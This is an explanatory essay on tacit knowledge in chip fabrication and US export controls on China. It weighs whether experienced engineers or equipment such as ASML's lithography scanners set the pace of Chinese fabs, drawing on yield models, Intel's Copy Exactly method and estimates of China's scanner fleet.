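# Tacit knowledge in chip fabrication and the value of controlling people rather than goods

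## How a chip factory learns, and what the October 2022 rule restricts

Chips are made on thin discs of silicon, called wafers, in factories called fabs. A fab deposits a film on the wafer, prints a pattern on it with light, etches the pattern into the film, cleans and measures the result, and starts again on the next layer. Each generation of this technology is called a process node and has a name in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm), though the names stopped matching any measured length on the chip long ago. At the most advanced nodes, a wafer goes through roughly a thousand steps over about three months. Only a few companies make chips at the newest nodes, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. They buy most of their machines from five toolmakers: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in California.

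On 7 October 2022 the US government moved to limit China's ability to make advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, restricted sales of these chips and of the equipment for making them. It also required Americans to obtain a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. BIS already restricted Americans' support for work on nuclear weapons, missiles and chemical weapons. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it extended those controls to chip factories, arguing that China's merging of civilian and military industry had made it hard to tell which items would end up in a weapons programme.

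The effect of such a rule depends on how a fab improves. If progress comes mostly from what experienced engineers know, losing some of those engineers should slow a Chinese fab even if it keeps its machines. If progress depends mostly on the machines, or if Chinese firms can train or hire replacements, the loss of American staff matters much less.

### Tacit and codified knowledge

This disagreement depends on the idea of tacit knowledge, a term that comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a person can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but cannot explain how. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people cannot fully write down, and that they learn by practice or by working beside someone who has it. Codified knowledge is what people have recorded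 in documents, recipes, drawings, software or data, so that others can copy it without the author's help. Know-how is everything needed to make a process work, both tacit and codified.

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi also recalled watching a new, imported machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary. It failed for a whole year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine ran well in Germany. This is an anecdote, and a bad gas supply or a faulty part could have caused the same result. Much of the evidence about fabs has the same weakness, because an outsider can rarely tell what is missing when a machine performs badly in a new place.

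A fab writes down a great deal of what it knows. The recipe for a plasma etch, for instance, is a file that lists gas flows, chamber pressure, radio-frequency power, wafer temperature and time. Anyone with the file and the same machine can load it. Choosing those numbers took judgement, and the fab needs that judgement again when they stop working. Suppose the etched trenches come out narrower at the bottom than at the top. More power, to pull the ions straight down, may correct the shape, but it also wears away the mask that protects the rest of the wafer. A different gas may spare the mask but leave residue in the trench. Ten settings with five plausible values each give nearly ten million combinations, too many to test. An engineer who met the same fault on an earlier node knows which two settings to try first.

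Matching chambers is a duller job and perhaps a better illustration. An etch tool usually has several chambers so that it can work on several wafers at once. The chambers contain the same parts and run the same recipe, but their results differ slightly because one has a more worn ring around the wafer, a thicker film of residue on its walls, or a valve that opens a few milliseconds late. At an advanced node, a difference in line width of less than a nanometre can matter. The toolmaker's manual gives a tolerance for every part, but an engineer can't use it to work out which of thirty differences, all within tolerance, is causing the mismatch on a particular tool with a particular recipe. Engineers get good at finding the cause by working through earlier mismatches.

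Some defects turn up only at the end of the line, when electrical tests show that a batch of wafers has failed, say in a ring near the edge. Any of several hundred steps could be the cause, and it may have happened two months earlier. Engineers compare the histories of good and bad wafers to find a tool that only the bad ones went through. They slice a failed chip and examine it under an electron microscope, and they run test wafers with one step altered. Someone who recognises that ring as the mark of a particular cleaning step can skip most of this work.

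Fabs keep turning engineers' judgement into software, which makes some tacit knowledge copyable. Programs now adjust recipes from wafer to wafer, flag chambers that are drifting, and search tool histories for possible causes of faults. The tacit share of know-how should therefore be largest when a process is new, which is also when a fab loses the most chips.

### Yield and the learning curve

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Even rare failures at each step can lower it a lot when there are many steps. If a chip has to pass a thousand steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance that all succeed is 0.999 to the thousandth power, or 37%. At 99.99% per step, the chance is 90%. In a real fab, some steps fail more than others, and a few bad ones often cause much of the loss, so finding them is a large part of raising yield.

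Engineers more often count defects than failed steps. The simplest model treats fatal defects as specks that land at random and independently of one another, with an average density of D per square centimetre. A chip of area A then catches A × D of them on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance that it catches none:

Y = exp(−A × D)

A large AI processor has an area of about 6 cm². At a yield of 40%, a chip that size has an average of 0.92 fatal defects, or about 0.15 per cm². At 80%, it has an average of 0.22, or about 0.037 per cm². To double its yield, the fab has to get rid of about three-quarters of its fatal defects. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 90 such chips, so the fab gets 36 good ones at 40% and 72 at 80%. If a wafer costs $10,000 to process, the cost of a good chip falls from about $280 to about $140.

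Under this formula, yield depends on the size of the chip. The defect density that gives 40% on a 6 cm² processor gives 86% on a 1 cm² phone chip, so a yield figure is of little use for judging the process without the chip's area. Engineers trying to tell whether a change to one step has helped are also looking for very small differences. If defects are spread evenly over a thousand steps, a density of 0.15 per cm² means that each step causes about one fatal defect every nine wafers, and a density of 0.037 means about one every 38.

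Real defects cluster more than the Poisson model assumes. Some chips catch several and their neighbours none, so the true yield at a given density is higher than the formula gives. Under the usual correction for clustering (the negative binomial model, with a clustering parameter of 2), the 6 cm² chip at 0.15 defects per cm² yields about 47%. The Poisson model also leaves out chips that fail for reasons other than specks, such as a layer sitting slightly off the layer below or transistors switching too slowly. These systematic losses take the most diagnosis, and they are often the larger part of the losses early in a yield ramp, the period in which a fab raises a new process to a profitable yield.

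Experiments are also slow. One that has to go through the whole line takes three months to produce a result, which allows about four rounds a year if each waits for the one before. To save time, fabs overlap their experiments and run shortened sequences. Even so, a wrong guess about what to test can waste months, and much of an experienced engineer's value comes from guessing right.

The learning curve is the usual summary of all this. Unit cost falls by a fixed fraction r with each doubling of cumulative output, so the nth unit costs C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − r). The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern in aircraft production in 1936. Suppose r is 20%, so b is about 0.32, and a fab's 1,000th wafer costs $10,000 to process. The 2,000th then costs $8,000, the 4,000th $6,400 and the 8,000th $5,120. To save roughly another $1,000 a wafer, the fab has to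 make 8,000 more, as many as it has made so far.

The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), found an average learning rate of 20 per cent across seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992. They also found that a firm learned about three times as much from a unit of its own output as from a unit of another firm's. The learning rate doesn't show how much each kind of learning contributes, because a fab that has made more wafers also has more data, better-adjusted machines and engineers with more practice, all of which lower costs together. Because learning depends on output, anything that holds down a fab's output, including a shortage of tools, also slows its learning.

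### Who holds the knowledge

A fab's own process engineers know how the steps affect one another. For example, they know that a slightly thicker film at step 200 will cause trouble at step 600. Field service engineers, whom toolmakers send to install, calibrate and repair machines inside customers' fabs, know one kind of machine across many fabs, so they have often seen a fault before the customer has. The toolmakers' designers know why the machine behaves as it does and can change it. A Chinese fab can hire process engineers from Taiwan or South Korea or train its own. It has much less control over a foreign toolmaker's service team, which comes with the machine and the contract and can leave when either ends. US citizens and permanent residents worked in all of these roles in 2022.

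### The US-person rule

The rule is in section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations (15 CFR 744.6) and took effect on 12 October 2022. It binds US citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals (mainly refugees and asylees) wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. For weapons programmes, the section defines "support" broadly, as any contract, service or employment that the person knows may help, but for chips BIS lists narrower activities. Under the August 2026 text of *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* in the eCFR, the government's online code, a US person needs a licence to authorise or carry out the delivery of goods, software or technology that the person knows is bound for an advanced fab, or to install, maintain, repair, refurbish or otherwise service such items there. The rule covers only items that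 other American export controls do not reach, which in practice means foreign ones. The fab must belong to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A person who does not know whether a fab is advanced still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. BIS generally reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

A fab counts as advanced if it makes logic chips, NAND flash memory or DRAM (a computer's working memory) that meets a technical threshold. For logic chips, this is a node of 16/14 nm or below, or any non-planar transistor (one that rises from the silicon surface, such as a fin). For NAND, it is 128 layers or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has redefined the DRAM threshold twice. It was originally a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines in the memory array) of 18 nm or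 less, according to the law firm Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022). In December 2024 BIS changed it to a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 µm² or a density above 0.288 gigabits per mm². In January 2025, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS widened it to a cell smaller than 0.0026 µm², a density above 0.20 gigabits per mm², or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias (the vertical wires that connect stacked memory chips) per die. According to BIS's slides, *Updates on Semiconductor Controls*, the January change extended the US-person rule to DRAM fabs that the December definition had missed.

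Two exclusions narrow the rule. On 28 October 2022 BIS published answers to common questions that exempted administrative and clerical work, such as arranging a shipment or preparing financial documents after a non-US person has approved the deal. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *BIS Publishes FAQs for Export Controls* (2022), warned that virtually any direct support for servicing remained off limits. The clerical exemption is now part of the regulation. BIS also added a larger exemption after toolmakers had withdrawn American staff from Chinese fabs. Under it, the chip provisions do not apply to individuals who work for a company based in the United States or a listed partner country, unless a Chinese company owns the majority of it. This rule therefore covers an American employed by a Chinese fab but not one employed by ASML, whatever other controls apply to the machine. Even for the fab's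 employee, the rule defines restricted activities by the items involved. It lists handing over technology but does not explicitly list tuning a recipe from experience, though a cautious engineer would probably assume that it covers both.

### Controls on equipment and chips

The narrow wording makes more sense alongside the controls on goods that came with it. From 7 October 2022 an exporter needed a licence for the listed chipmaking tools, and also for any item under US jurisdiction, including spare parts, that the exporter knew was bound for an advanced fab in China. These controls already covered American toolmakers' products, and the US-person rule dealt with Americans who handled other companies' products. Controls on chips followed on 21 October, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022).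 They relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods that companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment.

BIS has since tightened both sets of controls several times, though the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records some reversals on chips. The latest rule, released on 16 November 2026, covers computing power located outside China. According to the National Law Review (2026), a supplier in any country needs a licence for chips bound for a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The strictest chip controls apply to a single chip at 4,800 units, so the limit equals 2,500 such chips.

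| Date | Main controls on equipment and chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Licence for listed advanced chipmaking tools, and for any item under US jurisdiction bound for an advanced fab in China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 21 October 2022 | Licence for high-performance chips, computers that contain them, and goods for Chinese supercomputers | Gibson Dunn |
| October 2023 | New chip thresholds that caught Nvidia's A800 and H800, which the company had designed to fit under the old ones; more detailed equipment controls | Congressional Research Service |
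| September 2024 | Some dry-etch tools, EUV masks and chip-imaging electron microscopes; technology for gate-all-around transistors, the successor to fins | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| December 2024 | 24 more types of tool; two foreign direct product rules for equipment; high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM in AI processors | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| January 2025 | Contract chipmakers must presume that a logic chip at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise; add-ons that sharpen DUV immersion machines | Bureau of Industry and Security |
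| 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, then approval of sales in August for 15% of the proceeds; end of Samsung's and SK Hynix's standing authorisations for their Chinese plants from 31 December | Congressional Research Service |
| November 2026 | Licence for chips that give Chinese companies large-scale remote computing; new licence requirement for five third countries; repeal of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had declined to enforce | National Law Review |

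## The view that experienced engineers set the pace

Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, considered what kept China's chip industry behind America's. Writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, he ranked missing tacit knowledge above any lack of money, blueprints or products to take apart. He called it "the critical bottleneck". Three years later, people who shared this belief expected the US-person rule to do great damage. They mostly argued in fragments, but the fragments fit together into five steps:

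1. Raising yield takes judgement, above all about which possible fault to test first.
2. People pick up this judgement by working with someone who has it. "The transmission of skills is not done through the medium of the written word," as the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) put it in *The TEA Set*.
3. Few people have it, because few companies have ever brought up an advanced process. The market research firm IDTechEx, in an assessment that Semiconductor Digest (2022) published, wrote that the advanced fab "depends heavily on talent".
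4. Many of those in China learned the work in the United States. "American educated and trained Chinese are behind many of China's chip start-ups," according to Addison (2022), in *US persons rule 'paralyzes' China but will help Taiwan curb poaching*.
5. Removing them should therefore slow progress even where the tools stay. The fab loses their work, and their junior colleagues lose the people they were learning from.

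### The studies behind the argument

Collins studied the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at ordinary air pressure, where an electric current tends to jump through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem with pulses too short for an arc to form, and announced the device in early 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simple version could make another in a few days. Yet nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had sent someone to work there. He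 also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

Often the teachers did not know what mattered either. One laboratory passed on equations for the curved profile of the laser's electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One of its pupils found machining them that precisely impossible. But another British laboratory's laser worked with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory's worked with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

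Scientists who saw each other as competitors held things back, so some of what the papers lacked was not tacit knowledge. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins also conceded that he had picked a field unusually well suited to his thesis. The way the knowledge travelled is more awkward for the US-person rule. Of the twelve links Collins traced between laboratories, only four involved a long stay by a person. Visits and telephone calls were enough for the other eight, so a ban on employment alone would not have stopped most of the learning.

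MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. From the history of the bomb's spread and the recollections of its designers, they concluded that designing one also depends on knowledge "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". If all design work stopped and the last designers trained no successors, the world would, in a qualified sense, have uninvented the weapons. A country that wanted them again would have to partly reinvent them, even if it had the documents. Ritchie (2023) follows this argument in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counting the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

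The argument about uninvention applies to fabs only in a weakened form. Uninvention requires everyone who knows the craft to stop practising it permanently. The US-person rule removed some engineers from fabs, but their colleagues kept running the same lines every day. Addison's column compares the rule to Moscow's 1960 recall of the thousands of nuclear scientists it had sent to help China build a bomb. The recall may well have delayed China, but China tested its first bomb in October 1964, so the comparison is weak support for the word "paralyzes" in the column's title.

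Collins's laboratories had only letters, visits and the telephone. Despite globalisation and better communications since then, Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced weapons are harder to copy than they used to be because they have become so much more complex. Many scholars of international relations believe, by contrast, that latecomers have an advantage, since they can copy what the leaders paid to discover. Gilli and Gilli point out that Germany built a big-gun battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, while a century later China was still struggling to make fighters that could rival America's stealth aircraft. In an essay for War on the Rocks, an online magazine about military affairs, they attributed part of the difficulty to tacit know-how, quoting the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: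 "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen".

A modern fab is surely complex enough for the argument to apply. But know-how is only one of many reasons the Gillis give. A country that copies a stealth fighter also has to build the factories, materials and engines it needs, so we can't tell from its slow progress whether people or equipment held it back. By contrast, before the controls Chinese fabs could buy most of the machines that TSMC used, apart from EUV lithography. Studies that measure what visiting experts added to imported machines come closer to separating the effects of people and equipment.

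### What holders of the view predicted

In December 2019, Khan forecast that China "very likely will fail" to build a competitive photolithography industry within the next decade, meaning by the end of 2029, because of its shortage of skilled labour, the difficulty of the technology and the incumbents' monopoly. This forecast concerns companies that make lithography machines, not the fabs that use them. Khan called lithography equipment the primary choke-point in China's supply of AI chips, and expected that without imported tools Chinese fabs would eventually be stuck at 90 nm or worse. His brief is often cited for the importance of people, but in his account a shortage of experienced people limits China's chipmaking by keeping it from making the tools its fabs would need without imports. He also admitted that he could not tell how long China would need to acquire the know-how if it made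 a concerted effort.

The forecasts of October 2022 came within days or weeks of the rule. On 12 October the economist Hao Hong wrote on Twitter that the ban was "ripping the roots" of China's chip industry. *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms* (Gordon, 2022) reproduces the post. Addison quoted a Chinese entrepreneur based in the United States who said that China's chipmaking "was paralyzed overnight". IDTechEx was more measured, calling the ban on American staff "a major blow" and estimating that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, might need at least seven years to catch up with TSMC and Samsung even without restrictions.

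These writers had reasons for alarm. IDTechEx listed reports of Americans resigning one after another from the memory makers YMTC and CXMT. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, told its American employees to stop research work at once, and ASML told its staff in the United States to halt all contact with Chinese customers. But Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA were withdrawing service along with their staff, and the controls on equipment began in the same week. If a fab had stopped production that month, an outsider could not have told which of these changes was responsible.

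The headcounts are also smaller than the language suggests. IDTechEx cited a *Financial Times* figure of 200 people with US passports at Chinese chip organisations, and estimated that 43 American executives worked at 16 listed companies. The people it singled out ran or helped to run AMEC and Kingsemi, which make equipment, and GigaDevice, which designs chips, rather than fabs with yields to raise. Addison put the number of Taiwanese research engineers who had gone to work in mainland China before the pandemic at about 3,000, fifteen times the *Financial Times* figure. The rule covers them only if they are also US persons, and an engineer trained in California who went home on a Chinese passport could carry on as before. Even if the five-step argument is right about engineers, it could still overrate a rule that selects them by nationality.

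### Software and the Copy Exactly method

The main objection to the view is that much of what engineers once carried in their heads now sits in files. Toolmakers supply tested starting recipes with their machines, and sensors log the conditions in the chamber for each wafer. The programs that adjust recipes from wafer to wafer, called run-to-run controllers, go furthest. Suppose the depth of an etch, y, depends on its duration, u, as

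y = a + b × u

where b is 2 nm per second and a, the offset, starts at zero. To etch 100 nm, the controller sets 50 seconds. The chamber then drifts, and a wafer comes out at 96 nm, which implies an offset of −4. The controller moves its estimate only halfway, to −2, so as not to chase random noise. It sets the next wafer to 51 seconds, which gives 98 nm, and the one after to 51.5 seconds, which gives 99. No engineer has touched the machine, and none needs to. An engineer who resigns leaves all of this behind.

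The usual reply to this objection is that someone had to choose to measure depth and adjust time. If the etch has become shallow because a worn part is bending the ions, a longer etch restores the depth, but the trenches still lean. Software handles faults that someone has already understood, so the objection is probably strongest at older nodes.

Intel ran something close to an experiment on whether experienced engineers set the pace, over several generations of its factories. In the mid-1980s Japanese companies were beating it on cost and quality. Craig Barrett, who ran Intel's manufacturing and later chaired the company, went to Japan about 20 times to find out why. In the talk *Copy Exactly* (Stanford eCorner, 2009), he recalled concluding that the Japanese "weren't doing anything very sophisticated or anything very secret". They applied statistics and discipline to the factory floor.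 Intel trained its whole staff in the same methods, and by 1990 Japanese executives were visiting Intel to see how it was done.

Intel's other trouble was moving a process between its own plants. Each manager ran a different recipe on different equipment, and yield dropped whenever a new technology went from development to production. In an account that Intel (1998) published in its technical journal, the engineer Chris McDonald describes a 0.8-micron process that took about a year to reach equal yields at a new factory. From the 0.5-micron generation onwards, Intel told its engineers to copy everything that might affect the process, including the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. They had to match the new line to the old at four levels, each with statistical tests:

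- the physical inputs to each machine, such as gas flow, temperature and power;
- the result of each step, such as film thickness;
- test structures that combine several steps;
- the finished chip.

When something failed to match, they had to find the cause. McDonald warned them above all against adjusting one setting to compensate for another, since that might disturb something nobody was measuring.

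Two new factories then matched the yield of the development line. When a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring, engineers had so few differences to check that they traced it within a week to a typing error in a recipe. By 1998, McDonald wrote, new factories routinely had equal yields from the first test wafer. These results are Intel's own and come from processes far simpler than today's, but the improvement over a year's delay is large.

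A sceptic can take this as strong evidence that engineers' judgement is overrated, since Intel raised yields at new plants by forbidding engineers to use their own judgement. In another Intel account, *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, Gasser (1998) blames "uncontrolled engineering innovation" for limiting output during earlier transfers. If settings, drawings and training material are enough to reproduce a process, then a fab that has them can do without some of its veterans.

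Intel copied everything because nobody could list in advance which details mattered, so Copy Exactly can also be read as support for the view. McDonald mentions that the length of a cooling hose once had a catastrophic effect. A TEA laser builder might likewise have kept every dimension of a working model without knowing that a banister rail would do. The method also needs a working original, owners willing to share it, the same suppliers, and engineers from both sites who audit each other's lines. McDonald advised against using it to develop new technology, because he thought its strict discipline would dampen the creativity required. A Chinese fab that licensed a mature process could copy in this way, but one developing 7 nm on DUV machines has no foreign partner to give it access and is doing the kind of work that Intel left to judgement. On balance, Copy Exactly supports the view for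 new processes and undercuts it for established ones.

Evidence against the view would be a fab that lost its experienced engineers, kept its tools and the servicing they need, and still improved on schedule. Judging this requires a benchmark, such as the same fab's ramp at its previous node or another company's ramp at the same node with similar machines. Steady yields in the first few months would prove little either way, because the remaining staff can probably keep an existing process running for a good while. The view would be very hard to defend if the fab brought a new node to a profitable yield on time without replacing those engineers with people of similar experience, such as former ASML staff.

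## The view that equipment sets the pace

Khan called tacit knowledge the critical bottleneck in his 2019 brief, but he also named photolithography equipment as a key constraint on China's ability to make chips with features of 45 nm or less. Other analysts have since built a separate view on that second claim. They accept that raising yield takes judgement. But they argue that a fab's machines fix the finest pattern it can print, the number of steps it needs and the number of wafers it can finish in a month, and that its engineers decide only how close it comes to those limits.

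The argument rests mostly on lithography because ASML has so few competitors. The company held 94% of the world market for lithography machines in 2025, according to a JPMorgan estimate in The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*, and it has no commercial rival in EUV.

### What one exposure can print

In *How ASML took over the world*, Hacker describes how a fab prints a layer. The fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that softens under light, and a machine called a scanner projects light onto the wafer through a patterned plate. The fab washes off the softened areas, and an etching machine carves the pattern into the silicon underneath.

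Light spreads as it passes through fine openings, so lines can't sit arbitrarily close together. Engineers estimate the limit with the Rayleigh formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ falls as engineers improve the plate, the lighting and the photoresist. In a DUV immersion scanner λ is 193 nm, and the film of water lets NA reach 1.35. Good engineers get k₁ to just under 0.27, which gives a half-pitch of about 38 nm, the figure The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips* gives as the limit for DUV. In one exposure k₁ cannot go below 0.25, so perfecting everything except the scanner would reduce the half-pitch by only about 2 nm more. An EUV scanner uses 13.5 nm light and prints a half-pitch of 13 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap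 for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

At a half-pitch of 38 nm, lines repeat every 76 nm. On TSMC's 7 nm process, the tightest wires repeat about every 40 nm and the transistors' fins about every 30 nm. At 5 nm, the tightest wires repeat about every 28 nm. All of these are too fine for a single DUV exposure, but a single EUV exposure can print them.

ASML has never sold an EUV scanner to China, but *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department raised with the company a suspicion about where one of its machines had ended up. A single machine would be more useful to someone trying to copy it than to a fab that needs to print thousands of wafers a week.

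### Printing a layer in several passes

A fab without EUV has to build up its finest layers in several passes, a method called multi-patterning. It is not new. By 2010, Hacker notes, chipmakers could produce 22 nm features with 193 nm light in this way. To make wires 40 nm apart, the simplest version goes as follows:

1. The fab covers the layer with a hard film and a coat of photoresist.
2. It exposes every second wire. These are 80 nm apart, which one exposure can manage. It etches them into the hard film and strips off the resist.
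3. It coats the wafer again, shifts the pattern by 40 nm, exposes the wires in between and etches them into the same film.
4. It etches the combined pattern through the film into the layer below.

Fins 30 nm apart need another technique. The fab prints ridges 120 nm apart, deposits a thin film over them, and etches the film off the flat surfaces so that it remains only on the sides of the ridges. It then removes the ridges, which leaves two thin walls in place of each one, spaced 60 nm apart. Repeating the process with the walls as ridges brings the spacing down to 30 nm. This gives four times as many lines from one exposure, but they are all parallel stripes, and the fab needs further exposures to cut away the parts it doesn't want. At the 5 nm node, the wires need this fourfold treatment too, and the cuts are so close together that the fab has to spread them over several exposures.

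According to Tom's Hardware's article on ASML's roadmap, a 7 nm chip takes up to 34 patterning steps with DUV, compared with nine with EUV. Fabs that own EUV scanners use them only for the most critical layers, as Semiconductor Engineering explains, and print the rest with DUV. A fab without EUV has to print those critical layers in multiple passes, and each extra pass also requires coating, developing, etching, cleaning and measuring. A Chinese fab without EUV therefore needs more scanner time and more etching and deposition tools, and American controls restrict the best of those tools.

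### Why the extra passes lower yield

Successive passes never line up perfectly, and the scanner largely determines how small this misalignment, called overlay error, can be. The NXT:1980i, the ASML model that makes up most of China's fleet, has an overlay of 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*.

Suppose the fab aligns both passes to marks on the layer below, and each can be off by 2.5 nm. If the errors are independent, the two sets of wires can be off from each other by √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 nm. A 20 nm gap in the design then becomes 16.5 nm on one side of a wire and 23.5 nm on the other. Wires that are too close can leak current or short, and even if they don't, they interfere with each other and slow the chip. ASML's newer NXT:2100i has an overlay of 1.3 nm, and the same calculation gives about 1.8 nm. An EUV scanner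 prints all the wires in the layer in one pass, so this particular error doesn't arise.

More patterning steps also give stray particles more chances to land. If each step leaves 0.005 fatal defects per cm², nine steps leave 0.045, and the Poisson formula gives a 6 cm² AI processor a yield of 76%. Thirty-four steps leave 0.17, which cuts the yield to 36%. The yield of a 1 cm² phone chip falls only from 96% to 84%.

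The engineers in this example are equally good at both fabs, since every step is equally clean. To match the EUV fab's yield, the DUV fab's engineers would have to make each step nearly four times cleaner. The real gap is probably smaller, since chipmakers have had longer to perfect DUV, and EUV has random defects of its own because fewer particles of light reach each spot. Still, a fab with excellent engineers can have a low yield if its equipment requires more steps. It will also learn more slowly, because longer processing leaves time for fewer rounds of experiments.

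Outsiders can't judge the quality of a fab's engineers from its yield alone. American Affairs attributes low and inconsistent yields at SMIC to DUV machines "being pushed beyond their intended capabilities". Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has put SMIC's 7 nm defect density at about double that of TSMC's 5 nm and 6 nm processes. Either the extra passes that DUV requires or less experienced staff could produce a difference of that size on their own.

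Fabs that can buy either kind of scanner provide better evidence. In July 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts that memory makers were increasingly replacing multi-patterning with single EUV exposures because these cost less. Those companies have some of the most experienced engineers in the industry, but they still prefer to buy the machine.

### How many chips China's scanners could make

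In 2026 Khan and Nicholas Brown, both former US officials, quantified the argument for the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new Washington think tank they helped found. They estimate that Chinese-owned fabs imported 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026. About 270 were NXT:1980i machines, 28 were newer models and some 45 were older. About 90 arrived in 2024, when ASML sold 129 worldwide, and 89 in 2025, when it sold 131.

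Tom's Hardware points out that ASML's accounts show China bought an unusual amount in those years, but that nobody can reconstruct the yearly figures from them. The Dutch government began requiring licences for the NXT:1980i in September 2024, but it can still approve individual sales. Ball (2025) testified to Congress that the exports are difficult to control because the same kind of machine makes both unrestricted 28 nm chips and restricted 7 nm ones, and the Dutch allow exports to certain Chinese firms for making 28 nm chips.

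Brown described the model on ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about Chinese technology. It asks how many AI chips China could make if scanners were the only limit, and it makes four main assumptions:

- Chinese toolmakers solve etching and deposition, so that other tools no longer hold the fabs back.
- China moves every scanner it owns to its most advanced fabs.
- Those fabs make nothing but AI chips.
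- China can't build enough good immersion scanners of its own to expand production much until some way into the 2030s.

Even then, Brown said, the present fleet could not match American production of AI chips at any point through 2035, and would reach "something like a tenth of it". If China keeps importing at the rate of 2024 and 2025, however, it comes close to parity in about ten years in some scenarios where American growth tapers off and Beijing gives AI chips priority.

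The first three assumptions favour China, so Brown can call the result a ceiling. Khan's figure is lower. ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* summarises the same research as projecting about one Chinese AI chip for every 100 American ones by the mid-2030s if exports stop now. Brown's figure of a tenth may be higher because it assumes the whole fleet makes AI chips.

The result also depends on a forecast about the United States. In a fab with enough other tools, one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910C processors a year, or their equivalent, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal's article *美智庫籲美及盟友 「全面禁止」向中國出口DUV設備*. At that rate, 270 machines could support 27 million. For that to be a tenth of American output, American output would have to reach about 270 million a year. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria puts the whole US stock in October 2026 at more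 than 30 million chips, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which is somewhat faster than the 910C. If American output grows more slowly than forecast, China's maximum output would be a larger share of it, even with no additional scanners.

Imports may also have slowed already. China's share of ASML's machine sales fell from 33% in 2025 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026. Sales to China that quarter were roughly €0.9 billion, enough for about 15 scanners at the $60–80 million each that Brown quotes. At that rate, China would import about 60 scanners a year, even if its customers bought nothing else from ASML.

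The American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) expects China's existing fleet of scanners to be able to print millions of high-end logic dies (unpackaged chips) in 2026. AEI starts from a scanner that exposes 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million exposures a year if it never stops. It then allows for multi-patterning, which it estimates takes one and a half to two times the scanner hours per wafer that TSMC needs with EUV. AEI concludes that the 90 or so scanners bought in 2024 could sustain several million 7 nm-class wafers, and that the whole fleet can "almost certainly" print the 1.6 million dies Huawei wants in 2026.

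The two estimates are compatible because they use different benchmarks. AEI compares the fleet's output with what one company needs in one year, while Brown and Khan compare it with American production a decade from now. A million and a half dies would be a lot for Huawei but very little beside American output, and AEI itself puts China's present capacity at 1–2% of the US-led industry's. Both call for tighter controls on immersion scanners. Brown and Khan would ban all exports of them to China, as the MATCH Act now before Congress would, and restrict parts and maintenance for machines at advanced fabs, according to Tom's Hardware. AEI would restrict only the models that can make near-frontier chips, and would end servicing for them.

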